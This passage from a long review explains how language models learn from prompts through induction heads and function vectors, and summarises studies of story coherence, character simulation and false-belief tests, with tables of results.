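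This explains much of the disagreement. Min and colleagues had mostly tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, which rely more on recognition. GPT-3 could both recognize tasks and learn new pairings. Examples therefore identify tasks for models of all sizes and also teach new pairings to large ones, which answers Brown and colleagues' question. Pan and colleagues add that the learning may be modest. A model that labels good reviews "1" may have learned only a new name for a distinction between good and bad that it already knew from training.

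GPT-3 could learn labels with no prior meaning from examples in a prompt, but it could not learn to reverse labels that already had a strong meaning. If characters work the same way, a prompt could easily get GPT-3 to write a clock-mender who distrusts batteries, but getting it to write a famous miser as generous would be harder. The experiments all used classification tasks, so the comparison with characters is only a guess.

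### How a model repeats a surname

The best-understood mechanism behind in-context learning is a pair of attention heads that repeat a pattern from earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how it works. Suppose a story introduces Odile Renn, the invented clock-mender, and later reaches the word "Odile" again. If each name is one token, the network can supply her surname in three steps:

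1. At "Renn", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and copies information about that token into the residual stream. The position of "Renn" now carries a record that "Odile" came before it.
2. At the second "Odile", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, compares the current token with these records. The record at "Renn" matches, so the head attends to "Renn".
3. The induction head copies "Renn" into the residual stream at the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

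These steps work for any pair of tokens, because the heads compare positions in the text rather than use a stored list of names. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. A model can therefore repeat the surname of someone who never appears in its training data.

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and in the same period the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th token, on a geometric average.

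Once induction heads had formed, models were better at completing "Dursleys", a name repeated in the opening of *Harry Potter*. They were worse at predicting the passage's first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A similar tendency might explain why the narration in Sabeti's "Barry" kept using the name Death after the character had chosen to be called Doug.

When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models built only from attention layers, the models lost almost all of the benefit from earlier text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on made-up token sequences. Without induction heads, Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, but a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above it.

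For large models, Olsson and colleagues' evidence was mainly correlational, so some other change at the same point in training could have produced both the induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning. They suggest that induction heads in large models also match tokens that are similar but not identical. If a prompt contains "the clockmaker grumbled", for example, such a head might make "complained" more likely when "the watchmaker" appears later.

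### Carrying a task from one prompt to another

Some tasks can't be done by copying from the prompt. If a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", the answer for "early" is "late", which isn't in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task, which the paper calls a function vector.

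To find these heads, they ran many prompts for one task and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task clearly, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the good prompts. They kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer across many tasks. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of its 448 heads. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of the heads in this set, $A$:

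$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network as the model processed a new prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six simple tasks, such as finding opposites. The averages include only questions that the model could answer when given ten good examples.

| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
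|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary prose. When a sentence described coming across a word in a book and looking it up in a dictionary, GPT-J gave the word's opposite as its meaning 2.7% of the time without the vector and 46.0% with it.

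Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers a procedure in later layers and does not itself contain the answers. This supports the view that examples often select something the model can already do.

Function-vector heads appear to matter more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy, especially in larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled each kind of head in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Because some heads do both jobs to some degree, in one test they disabled induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference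 between the two effects grew with model size.

The result depends on how in-context learning is defined. Olsson and colleagues' measure compares how well a model predicts the 500th token with how well it predicts the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the difference shrank as models grew. Continuing a story is more like predicting the 500th token than answering a quiz with ten examples, so induction heads may still be important for fiction. They may also help function vectors to develop, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but found no heads that had changed in the other direction.

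Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, tested whether separate heads support the two abilities Pan and colleagues described. Some heads steered the model towards the set of possible answers, and others towards the right answer over the wrong ones. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the top 10% of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% for recognising the possible answers, but only in about the top 50% for choosing the right one. The heads that choose an answer attended more to the new question. In a dialogue, induction heads might therefore help more with producing the right kind of reply than with choosing one that suits the question.

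### What the training data has to contain

GPT-3's training objective did not explicitly include in-context learning, so researchers have looked for its origin in the data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on images of handwritten letters and other symbols, each followed by a number as its label. Each sequence had eight labelled images and a ninth for the model to label. During training, the model could either memorise each symbol's label or find the same symbol earlier in the sequence and copy its label. The test used new symbols with newly assigned labels, so only the second method would work.

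The transformers learned to use earlier examples in a sequence only when symbols both appeared in clusters, several times in one sequence, and came from a large set in which each symbol was rare. The ability was stronger when a symbol's label could change from one sequence to another.

Names in fiction meet these conditions. A minor character's name may be rare in the training data but appear on every page of one novel, and "Tom" is a different person in each book that uses the name. A model therefore has to use the earlier pages to predict the text well. Chan and colleagues mention people among the things that occur in clusters in natural data, but their experiments used no stories or other prose.

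When a few symbols were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are, one model could both remember common symbols and learn new ones from the sequence. A model needs both abilities to write Sherlock Holmes as well as Odile Renn. LSTMs failed to learn from the sequence, but they had done better than transformers on Xie and colleagues' artificial language, so the advantage of transformers depends on the task.

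*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a model that learned without human text and could still infer rules, such as reversing a string or adding numbers, from examples in its prompt. Training on fixed sets of artificial data gave much weaker or narrower results.

Induction heads form very early in training at any model size, provided the model has at least two layers and several heads, according to earlier work cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simplified task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

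In-context learning can also fade as training continues. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on a task like Chan and colleagues'. At first, the model used the symbol-label pairs in the sequence to label a symbol. Later, it switched to a hybrid strategy, choosing whichever label in the sequence it had learned to associate with that symbol during training, even if the sequence paired the label with a different symbol.

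In a story about Sherlock Watson and John Holmes, a model with this hybrid strategy would write "Holmes" after "Sherlock", because the name is in the story and usually follows "Sherlock" in other texts. Singh and colleagues prevented the switch by using exactly the same image in the examples and the question. The fading may happen only in small set-ups like this one, since Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in the Pythia language models rose throughout training.

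The balance between recognising tasks and learning them also shifts during training. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

### Imitating a character from eight lines

In *Meet Your Favorite Character*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested few-shot learning directly on characters. They chose ten characters from television shows, including *The Simpsons*, *Friends* and *Star Trek*, and picked eight lines for each that best showed how the character talks. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters had to reply to new remarks in the character's style.

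One prompt listed the eight lines as quotations. Others turned them into a dialogue by putting a remark from someone else before each line. A program chose these remarks from a collection of conversations, either at random or to suit both the character's line and the new remark GPT-3 had to answer. For comparison, the team also used the remarks that came before the lines in the original scripts. They scored the replies with a classifier trained to identify characters, and asked people to rate style and appropriateness from 0 to 2.

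| Prompt | Classifier's probability for the right character | Style rating | Appropriateness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the character and show only | 14% | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Eight lines as quotations | 21% | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| Dialogue with matched remarks | 48% | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Dialogue with random remarks | 48% | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Dialogue with the original remarks | 46% | 1.29 | 1.25 |

The dialogue layout more than doubled the classifier's score, and random remarks worked almost as well as matched ones. This resembles Min and colleagues' finding that the layout of the examples matters more than whether each answer fits its question. The human ratings rose much less, and appropriateness fell slightly. In one reply, the model's Marge Simpson sounds like Marge but barely answers an offer to pick her up at noon: "Homer, you are my rock! I'm counting on you!"

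These characters are famous, so the model may have recognised them from its training. Using an invented character with an arbitrary habit, such as mentioning a colour in every answer, would avoid this problem, much as Pan and colleagues avoided it by using numbers as labels. Han and colleagues also scored only single replies, so their results do not show whether a character would stay consistent through a scene.

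### Names and habits compared with motives and secrets

These mechanisms could produce several parts of Odile Renn's interview. Induction heads could supply her surname and repeat phrases such as "We asked", which would help maintain the interview format. A function vector might encode her curtness as a rule for turning any question into a put-down. That rule would be more complex than the tasks Todd and colleagues tested, many of which had one-word answers.

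Her wish to buy back the boat is harder to explain this way. Suppose a customer offers her a large sum to mend a clock that runs on a battery. She has a reason to refuse because she dislikes batteries, but the money would help her buy back the boat. The prompt has no earlier scene in which she faced such a choice, so the model has no example to copy or pattern to apply. It has to combine two facts about her with a new situation, and none of these experiments tested whether it can.

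Secrets are harder still, because copying from earlier text can reveal them. In the *Harry Potter* passage, Mrs Dursley pretends that she has no sister, although the narrator has mentioned the sister several times. If a neighbour asks about her family, she has to avoid the word "sister", but an induction head would make that word more likely wherever the wording resembles an earlier sentence. To write her reply, the model has to distinguish what the narrator has stated from what the neighbour knows.

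## How well generated stories hold together

Unlike the early users of GPT-3, researchers in controlled studies fix the prompts in advance and have people or programs judge the stories without first picking out the good ones. These studies cover models from the smallest GPT-2 to those of 2026, and stories from five sentences to about 9,000 words long.

### What GPT-2 could recognise but not write

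*Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu et al., 2019) compared the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, with the Fusion Model, a network twice as large that other researchers had designed for storytelling. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on stories that Reddit users had written from short prompts, while the Fusion Model had been trained only on those stories. Each model wrote 1,000 stories of 150 words at each of several sampling settings. The team evaluated the stories with automatic measures and no human judges.

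GPT-2 was good at recognising a story told in the right order. See and colleagues took the first 15 sentences of human-written stories and made 14 copies of each, each with one pair of neighbouring sentences swapped. GPT-2 gave the original the highest probability about 98% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. It also identified which of ten prompts a story had been written for 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the Fusion Model.

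GPT-2's own stories were much worse. One prompt said that people prolong the Queen of England's life whenever they say "long live the queen". When GPT-2 chose each token from the ten most likely, it had the Queen explain that "this queen is the reason why she's not being allowed to die". A wider choice of tokens stopped the repetition, but See and colleagues found that the resulting stories lacked common sense and coherence across sentences. A model can thus rank a well-ordered story above a scrambled one without being able to write a well-ordered story itself. The same caution applies to GPT-3's high score on StoryCloze, because that test also compared ready-made texts.

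### How readers rated GPT-3

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 people whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. The stories all began "Once upon a time" and stopped at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words. Readers correctly identified the source of 62% of the stories when the model was the largest GPT-2, but only 48% when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

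The readers' reasons show that this is weak evidence of coherence. Nearly half concerned form, such as spelling and style, and only a quarter concerned content. One GPT-3 story describes a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son. A reader attributed it to a human, reasoning that a machine wouldn't understand that wish. But the passage is short and the pirate never has to act on his wish, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3 would have kept his behavior consistent with it.

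Clark and colleagues then tried training new readers on a few examples with explanations. This doubled the share of comments about content and raised accuracy on stories to 57%, although the gain for stories alone was not statistically significant.

In *The Next Chapter*, Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) had people rate stories by GPT-3 and competing models on a scale from 1 to 5. They used text-davinci-001, which they describe as the largest initial version of GPT-3, although OpenAI used that name for a version with some post-training. Its prompt contained two or three sample stories. The competing models had at most about 460 million parameters and had been fine-tuned on stories. Some also had components for planning a plot or using common knowledge. Two groups, one of crowdworkers and one of 15 university volunteers, both judged stories from 20 prompts of every kind, with three people rating each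 story.

| Coherence (crowdworkers / volunteers) | GPT-3 | Best fine-tuned model | Human authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories, five sentences | 4.43 / 4.73 | 3.48 / 4.03 | 4.58 / 4.38 |
| Reddit fiction, about ten sentences | 4.67 / 4.65 | 3.08 / 3.03 | 4.22 / 4.07 |
| News stories | 4.52 / 4.33 | 3.37 / 3.45 | 4.10 / 4.00 |

The fine-tuned models were better at fluent sentences than at coherent stories. For Reddit fiction, crowdworkers gave them 3.3 to 3.5 for fluency but 2.6 to 3.1 for coherence. GPT-3 scored above 4 on both.

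Differences between the stories make GPT-3's lead over human authors less impressive. The researchers had cut the human Reddit stories to ten sentences, so many stopped without an ending. GPT-3's news stories had less room for contradictions because they averaged under 150 words, compared with about 500 for the human ones, even when the prompt contained long examples or asked for more.

Some of the coherence may also have come from existing sources. Xie, Cohn and Lau searched the web for the sources of ten GPT-3 news stories and found that seven retold real events, with most of the names and details correct. Plagiarism software had found little overlap because the wording was new. Only one of ten pieces of fiction had such a source, so copying is a weaker explanation for GPT-3's high ratings for fiction, though ten is a small sample.

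### Contradictions that readers miss

A high rating is weak evidence of consistency if readers overlook contradictions. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, measured this with news paragraphs of 80 to 145 tokens. They trained crowdworkers to mark faulty passages and label each with one of ten error types, including redundancy, bad arithmetic and self-contradiction. Ten people marked each of 1,300 paragraphs, which came from human journalists, two sizes of GPT-2, the news-writing model Grover, and GPT-3.

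Larger models produced fewer incoherent passages and fewer violations of common sense, but their text contained more self-contradictions than that of the smallest GPT-2. Dou and colleagues explain that the smallest model's text was so often incoherent that it had few chances to contradict itself. The number of contradictions can therefore rise as a model improves, because a story can contradict a detail, such as a woman's job mending clocks, only after establishing it.

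A single annotator marked only 9% of the words that at least one of the other nine had marked as self-contradictory. If readers noticed contradictions independently at that rate, a panel of three would miss about three-quarters of them. The coherence ratings in the table above are therefore probably too generous, for both human authors and models.

The sampling settings also had a large effect on the number of errors. When GPT-3 always took the most likely token, annotators marked more errors in its text than in that of a GPT-2 with less than a hundredth of its parameters. Adding a penalty for repeated words reduced the errors to about the level of human writing.

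### Where a story's consistency comes from

GPT-3 rarely kept a story going for long without help. *Re3* (2022) describes a program that used it to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words, about ten times as long as earlier systems had managed. At 0.7 words per token, that is 2,900 to 3,600 tokens, more than the original GPT-3 could take in at once. The program worked in four stages:

1. **Plan.** GPT-3 wrote a plan for the story.
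2. **Draft.** The program built a new prompt for each passage, and GPT-3 wrote the next part of the story from it.
3. **Rewrite.** The program compared alternative continuations and ranked them.
4. **Edit.** The program made small changes where a new passage disagreed with the facts in earlier ones.

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-3 write stories of similar length with a "rolling window", which keeps only the most recent text in the prompt.

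Early users had done much of this work by hand, and *Re3* automated it. Its design suggests that GPT-3 could write a good passage when given the right information but needed something else to select what information to keep. The editing stage suggests that drafts could contradict earlier passages even with a carefully chosen prompt.

Readers who rate these stories for coherence are rating GPT-3 and the program that prompts it together. If a character's limp returns in the last scene, readers can't tell from the text whether GPT-3 kept track of it or a note in the prompt mentioned it. Ratings can show which of two systems writes more consistent stories under the same conditions, but to find out how a system keeps its stories consistent, researchers have to change part of it and check whether the stories stay consistent.

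*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) tested how small a model can be and still write coherent stories. It trained very small models on short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written using only words a three- or four-year-old would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, less than 1/17,000 of GPT-3's number, wrote fluent and consistent stories several paragraphs long. Models with about 125 million parameters trained on ordinary text rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words. GPT-4 graded the stories as a teacher would. Since it had also written some of the training stories, it may have favoured writing that resembled its own.

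Some of the successful models had only one transformer layer. The induction heads described earlier need at least two, so a model must be able to keep a simple story consistent without them, perhaps by copying a name that appeared recently or following a familiar plot. GPT-3's size probably mattered more for writing about almost any subject than for keeping a simple story consistent.

### Newer models and longer stories

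Close reading can pick up things that a five-point scale misses. Shanahan and Clarke (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Creativity from a Literary Perspective*, worked with GPT-4 on the opening of an imaginary novel in which Effie, a sixteenth-century housemaid, falls asleep in a cupboard and wakes in the twenty-first century. The narration stayed within what she could know, describing a car as "a strange carriage with no horses" and phones as glowing rectangles in people's hands. But GPT-4 kept using clichés, even when prompted not to. This was a single case study with long, carefully written prompts, and the passages were short.

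Voice may be easier for a model to imitate than plot. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models*, had seven models continue five novels that came out after the models did, so the models could not have memorised them. The continuations matched the novelists' language better than their narrative structure.

Longer stories give a model more chances to contradict itself. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 prompts asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and gave them to a range of models. A checking program based on OpenAI's o4-mini searched the stories for pairs of passages that could not both be true and quoted them as evidence.

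To test the program, the team planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists found 17% of them. The program found 55%, and 88% of the contradictions it reported were real. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the true rates are about 1.6 times those in the table.

| Model | Average length in words | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Facts and details | Time and plot | Characters |
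|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.061 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 0.224 | 0.128 | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.54 | 0.201 | 0.129 | 0.011 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 | 0.163 | 0.440 | 0.036 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 3.45 | 1.079 | 1.050 | 0.133 |

The program found about one contradiction per eleven GPT-5 stories and more than one per three Claude Sonnet 4.5 stories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Two systems that plan or write in several stages, as *Re3* did, scored 0.67 and 1.03, worse than the best single models. They were built on different models, though, so this does not show that planning is useless.

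Most of the errors concerned details, such as names, numbers and appearances, or the order and timing of events. In one story set in Victorian London, Lady Emily sends a message on her iPhone and posts on Instagram. Errors about characters made up only 2% to 5% of the totals in the table, probably not just because the checker missed them, since it was better at finding planted errors about characters than any other kind. But this category covers memories, knowledge and skills, so a character quietly giving up an aim, as the man in "Barry" gave up his wish to live, would fit better under abandoned plot elements, which count towards time and plot.

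The number of errors per word stayed about the same as stories got longer. *ConWriter* (2026), which describes a system for controlling consistency in long stories, also notes that the error rate need not rise with length, but cautions that this does not make long stories easier to write. If the rate held, an 80,000-word novel would contain about four detectable contradictions if written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about one if written by GPT-5, although Li and colleagues did not test anything that long.

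When a story contradicted an earlier fact, that fact was often far back in the text. For contradictions about geography, the average gap between the original statement and the conflicting one was 31% of the story's length. In a story of 9,000 words, that is about 2,800 words, or 4,000 tokens. The original statement would no longer fit in GPT-3's context window by then, but it would fit in a modern one. A longer window removes only one cause of contradictions, because a model can also fail to use a fact that is still in its context.

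Li and colleagues also measured uncertainty in two Qwen models, using the entropy of their next-token probabilities, and found it 12% and 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. They suggest that a program could run a check whenever uncertainty rises. But they did not compare the errors with correct statements of the same kind. A model may be less certain whenever it writes a date or a place name, even a correct one.

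### Forty stories continued by their characters

A story can be free of contradictions and still have characters who never do what their personalities call for. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a character's behaviour comes from its description and how much from the model playing it. They cut off twenty English short stories published in 2026 and twenty unpublished Chinese drama scripts, each at a point 50% to 70% of the way through. A program then used the text up to that point to write a card for each main character, listing the character's traits, relationships, private knowledge, memories and goals.

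GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus then each continued all forty stories. In each continuation, one model played all the main characters, while other programs described the consequences of their actions and decided when the story was over. Nothing steered the plot towards an ending. This produced 240 continuations, or replays, to compare with what the human authors had written.

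The characters stayed recognisable. At five points in each replay, the researchers interviewed the characters about who they were, what they knew and how they would react. A judging model scored the answers against the cards. Every model averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 for knowledge, relationships and traits, and the typical character's score did not fall as the story went on.

The replays followed the original plots less faithfully. On a seven-point scale of how close the central conflict was to being settled, the original stories rose by about three points and the replays by less than one. By the end, the conflict scored six or seven in 39 of the 40 originals but only 44 of the 240 replays. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts, and two years later she is engaged to the man who made the offer. In all six replays she neither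 accepts nor refuses.

Only seven replays ended with a goal achieved. Another 118 ended in a standstill, in which the characters kept their goals but stopped making progress, and 102 ran out of rounds while the story was still developing. These labels are rough because human annotators often disagreed about how a story had ended. The replays also had no author to arrange events so that a conflict reached a climax. People playing the same characters under the same rules might have left many conflicts unresolved too, but the study didn't make that comparison.

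To separate the character from the model, Zhang, Xu and colleagues identified 3,846 points where a character made a choice with consequences. At each point, they removed the card but kept the character's name, location, factual memories and the story so far, then had the same model choose again. The judge sorted actions into five levels of force and decided, without seeing the actual choice, which level fit the card and whether a neighbouring level would also fit. The main analysis used 2,824 of these choices, leaving out characters who had done poorly in the interviews.

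| Action the card called for | Share of choices | Chosen with the card | Chosen without the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield: give way or drop a claim | 4.5% | 67% | 59% |
| Hold: wait or avoid acting | 6.8% | 69% | 66% |
| Press: pursue a goal by ordinary means | 52.9% | 86% | 80% |
| Oppose: refuse, accuse or make demands | 18.3% | 85% | 70% |
| Cross a line: threaten, steal, deceive or use force | 17.5% | 80% | 66% |

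Without the card, the model chose an action that the card allowed about three times in four. Its action was milder than the card called for in about one choice in six and more forceful in one in ten. Adding the card demonstrably changed the action to one that suited the character in only 7% to 18% of choices, depending on the model.

A character could also describe itself accurately and then act out of character. On her card, Isolde Varne puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she scored 100 for traits in her interviews. Yet when the card called for a forceful act, she backed down, as the model did without the card. Across all the characters, a high interview score did not predict that the card would influence their actions more.

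There are two reasons not to read "three in four" as the share of a character that comes from the model. First, more than half of the choices called for pressing on by ordinary means, such as asking, negotiating or going somewhere, which almost any protagonist would do. Second, after the card was removed, the prompt still contained the story so far, which the model had written with the card in place. The character's earlier actions in that story work like the examples in a few-shot prompt. This may be why models still crossed a line at 66% of the points where the missing card would have called for it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat their figure for the card's influence as a minimum.

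They also had GPT-5.5 replay all forty stories with no cards from the start. These versions moved even further from the originals in plot intensity and progress towards a resolution, and none ended with a goal achieved. The cards therefore made the plots somewhat livelier, but the plots still tended to stall.

### How much of the caution comes from post-training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the shared defaults to current post-training. Their experiment can't confirm this, because all six models had been post-trained. Removing a character's card shows how an assistant acts without it, which may be quite different from what a base model would write.

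Comparisons by Davis and Marcus and by Kang and colleagues give some indirect support, since both suggest that writing becomes less varied after post-training. OpenAI's wedding-party experiment shows that a reward can also change plots. But none of these studies measured how boldly characters act when something is at stake.

The caution is easier to attribute to post-training than the missing endings are. In 2020, GPT-3 had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court, which was not a cautious choice. Developers also train assistants not to threaten, steal or deceive, and *ANIMASK* counts these acts as crossing a line. GPT-5.5 carried them out at 64% of the points where a card called for them, while the other five models did so at 79% to 87%. This difference could reflect how each company trains its assistant, although the models' original training data also differed.

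Sabeti had already run into trouble with endings in 2020, using the base GPT-3. A direct test would have a base model and its post-trained version replay the same stories with the same cards. If the base model's secretary usually accepted or refused the offer while the post-trained model's kept waiting, post-training would be the likely cause. If both kept waiting, the cause would more likely be the simulation's rules or something both models had learned from predicting text.

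## Whether models keep track of objects and characters' beliefs

Researchers have looked for evidence that models keep a record of where things are and what each character knows. They have asked models questions about short stories, and changed a model's activations to see whether its answers change as predicted. Ratings of stories and counts of contradictions do not show whether a model has any such record.

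### The false-belief task

Most of the questions follow a test that psychologists designed for children in the 1980s, the false-belief task. The best-known version has two characters called Sally and Anne. Here is an invented example:

> Odile Renn puts a letter in her desk and goes out for bread. While she is away, her nephew Piet moves the letter to the clock case. Odile comes back and wants to read the letter. Where will she look first?

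Odile will look in the desk, because she doesn't know that Piet has moved the letter. Young children tend to say she will look in the clock case. Someone who reasons out the answer has to keep the letter's real location separate from where Odile believes it is.

A program could also get this answer by simply naming the first place mentioned. Small changes to the story show whether it is following that rule, or the opposite rule of naming the last place.

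| Change | Right answer | "Name the first place" | "Name the latest place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Desk | Desk | Clock case (wrong) |
| Odile watches Piet through the window | Clock case | Desk (wrong) | Clock case |
| Piet tells her what he did | Clock case | Desk (wrong) | Clock case |
| The question asks where Piet will look | Clock case | Desk (wrong) | Clock case |

Neither rule gives the right answer for all four. Much of the dispute over language models has been about whether they get the altered versions right as well as the original.

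### GPT-3's answers

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 on 1,342 questions about what characters in computer-generated stories believed. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get 50%. The largest GPT-3 got 60% at best. On factual questions, such as where an object really was, it got 90% to 100%. GPT-3 could usually keep track of an object, but it was poor at working out which characters knew the object had been moved.

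Putting more than four worked examples in the prompt hardly helped. With four examples, GPT-3 did best on stories in which the character had seen the object move, apparently because it tended to name the object's latest location.

A second test used multiple-choice questions, each with three options, about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. GPT-3 answered 55% correctly, more than 30 points below people, and did better on questions about the main character than on those about anyone else. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children. Asked what Tracy will want to do next, GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might want. In a story, the same mistake would give one character another's motive.

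Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote 192 new passages in which someone moves an object while its owner is either watching or away. They balanced which place each passage mentioned first and last, so that always picking the first or the last wouldn't work. The model text-davinci-002 gave the higher probability to the right place 74.5% of the time, and people were right 82.7% of the time. The human figure excludes the 513 of 1,156 participants who failed a check on whether they had followed the passage.

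However, text-davinci-002 had gone through post-training. When the models had to supply the next word themselves, text-davinci-002 got 73.4% right and the base GPT-3 got 60.4%. The smallest models did no better than chance. Two teams using different stories found that the base model was right about 60% of the time, which suggests some sensitivity to what characters know, but far too little to rely on in a plot that depends on a secret.

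The wording of the final sentence also affected text-davinci-002's answers. Ending the passage with "Sean thinks the book is in the" made the model favor the book's original location, while ending it with "Sean goes to get the book from the" made it favor the actual location. Trott and colleagues infer that the model had learned to associate words like "thinks" with false beliefs. People do often write "she thinks" when they are about to reveal that she is wrong, but that pattern has nothing to do with what Sean saw.

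### Higher scores and altered stories

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) tested models for theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other unobservable states to people. On 40 false-belief tasks, the model Kosinski describes as the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, text-davinci-003 solved 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that the ability may have appeared as a by-product of learning language, since stories are full of people who believe different things.

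Half of the tasks used a mislabelled container. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. The models correctly predicted that she would believe the bag held chocolate.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman then altered the stories so that Sam has no reason to believe the label, and measured how GPT-3.5 completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023).

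| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

GPT-3.5 also failed when Ullman asked about the character who moved the object in a story like the one about Odile's letter. Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket. Following the rule "name the first place" would lead to the same mistake.

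Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than an average score. If a machine correctly multiplies a hundred pairs of small numbers but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones. The model was also sensitive to details irrelevant to the story. With the transparent bag, it correctly predicted that Sam, delighted by her find, loves eating popcorn, but when there was an accidental extra space before one sentence, it predicted chocolate instead.

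Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures do not show how often a model fails. The criticism led to a stricter test in the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, where each task has eight versions of a story. In one version a character has a false belief, three versions remove the reason for it, and the other four repeat these with the two places or contents swapped. Each version has a question about the facts and one about the belief, and a model must answer all 16 correctly to solve the task.

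| Model | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 70% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 75% |

Most of the drop for text-davinci-003 came from adding the stories without a false belief, so its 90% had partly reflected a tendency to predict that characters would be wrong. GPT-4 held up much better. But the scoring exaggerates the gap between them, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave about arithmetic. If errors were independent, a model that answered 90% of individual questions correctly would solve 19% of the tasks, and one that answered 98% correctly would solve 72%.

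Some of GPT-4's continuations included details nobody had asked for. When Sam opened the bag in the prompt, GPT-4 added that she was surprised to find popcorn. This is closer to writing fiction than to taking a test, because the model used Sam's false belief to continue the story.

### Why a transparent bag causes trouble

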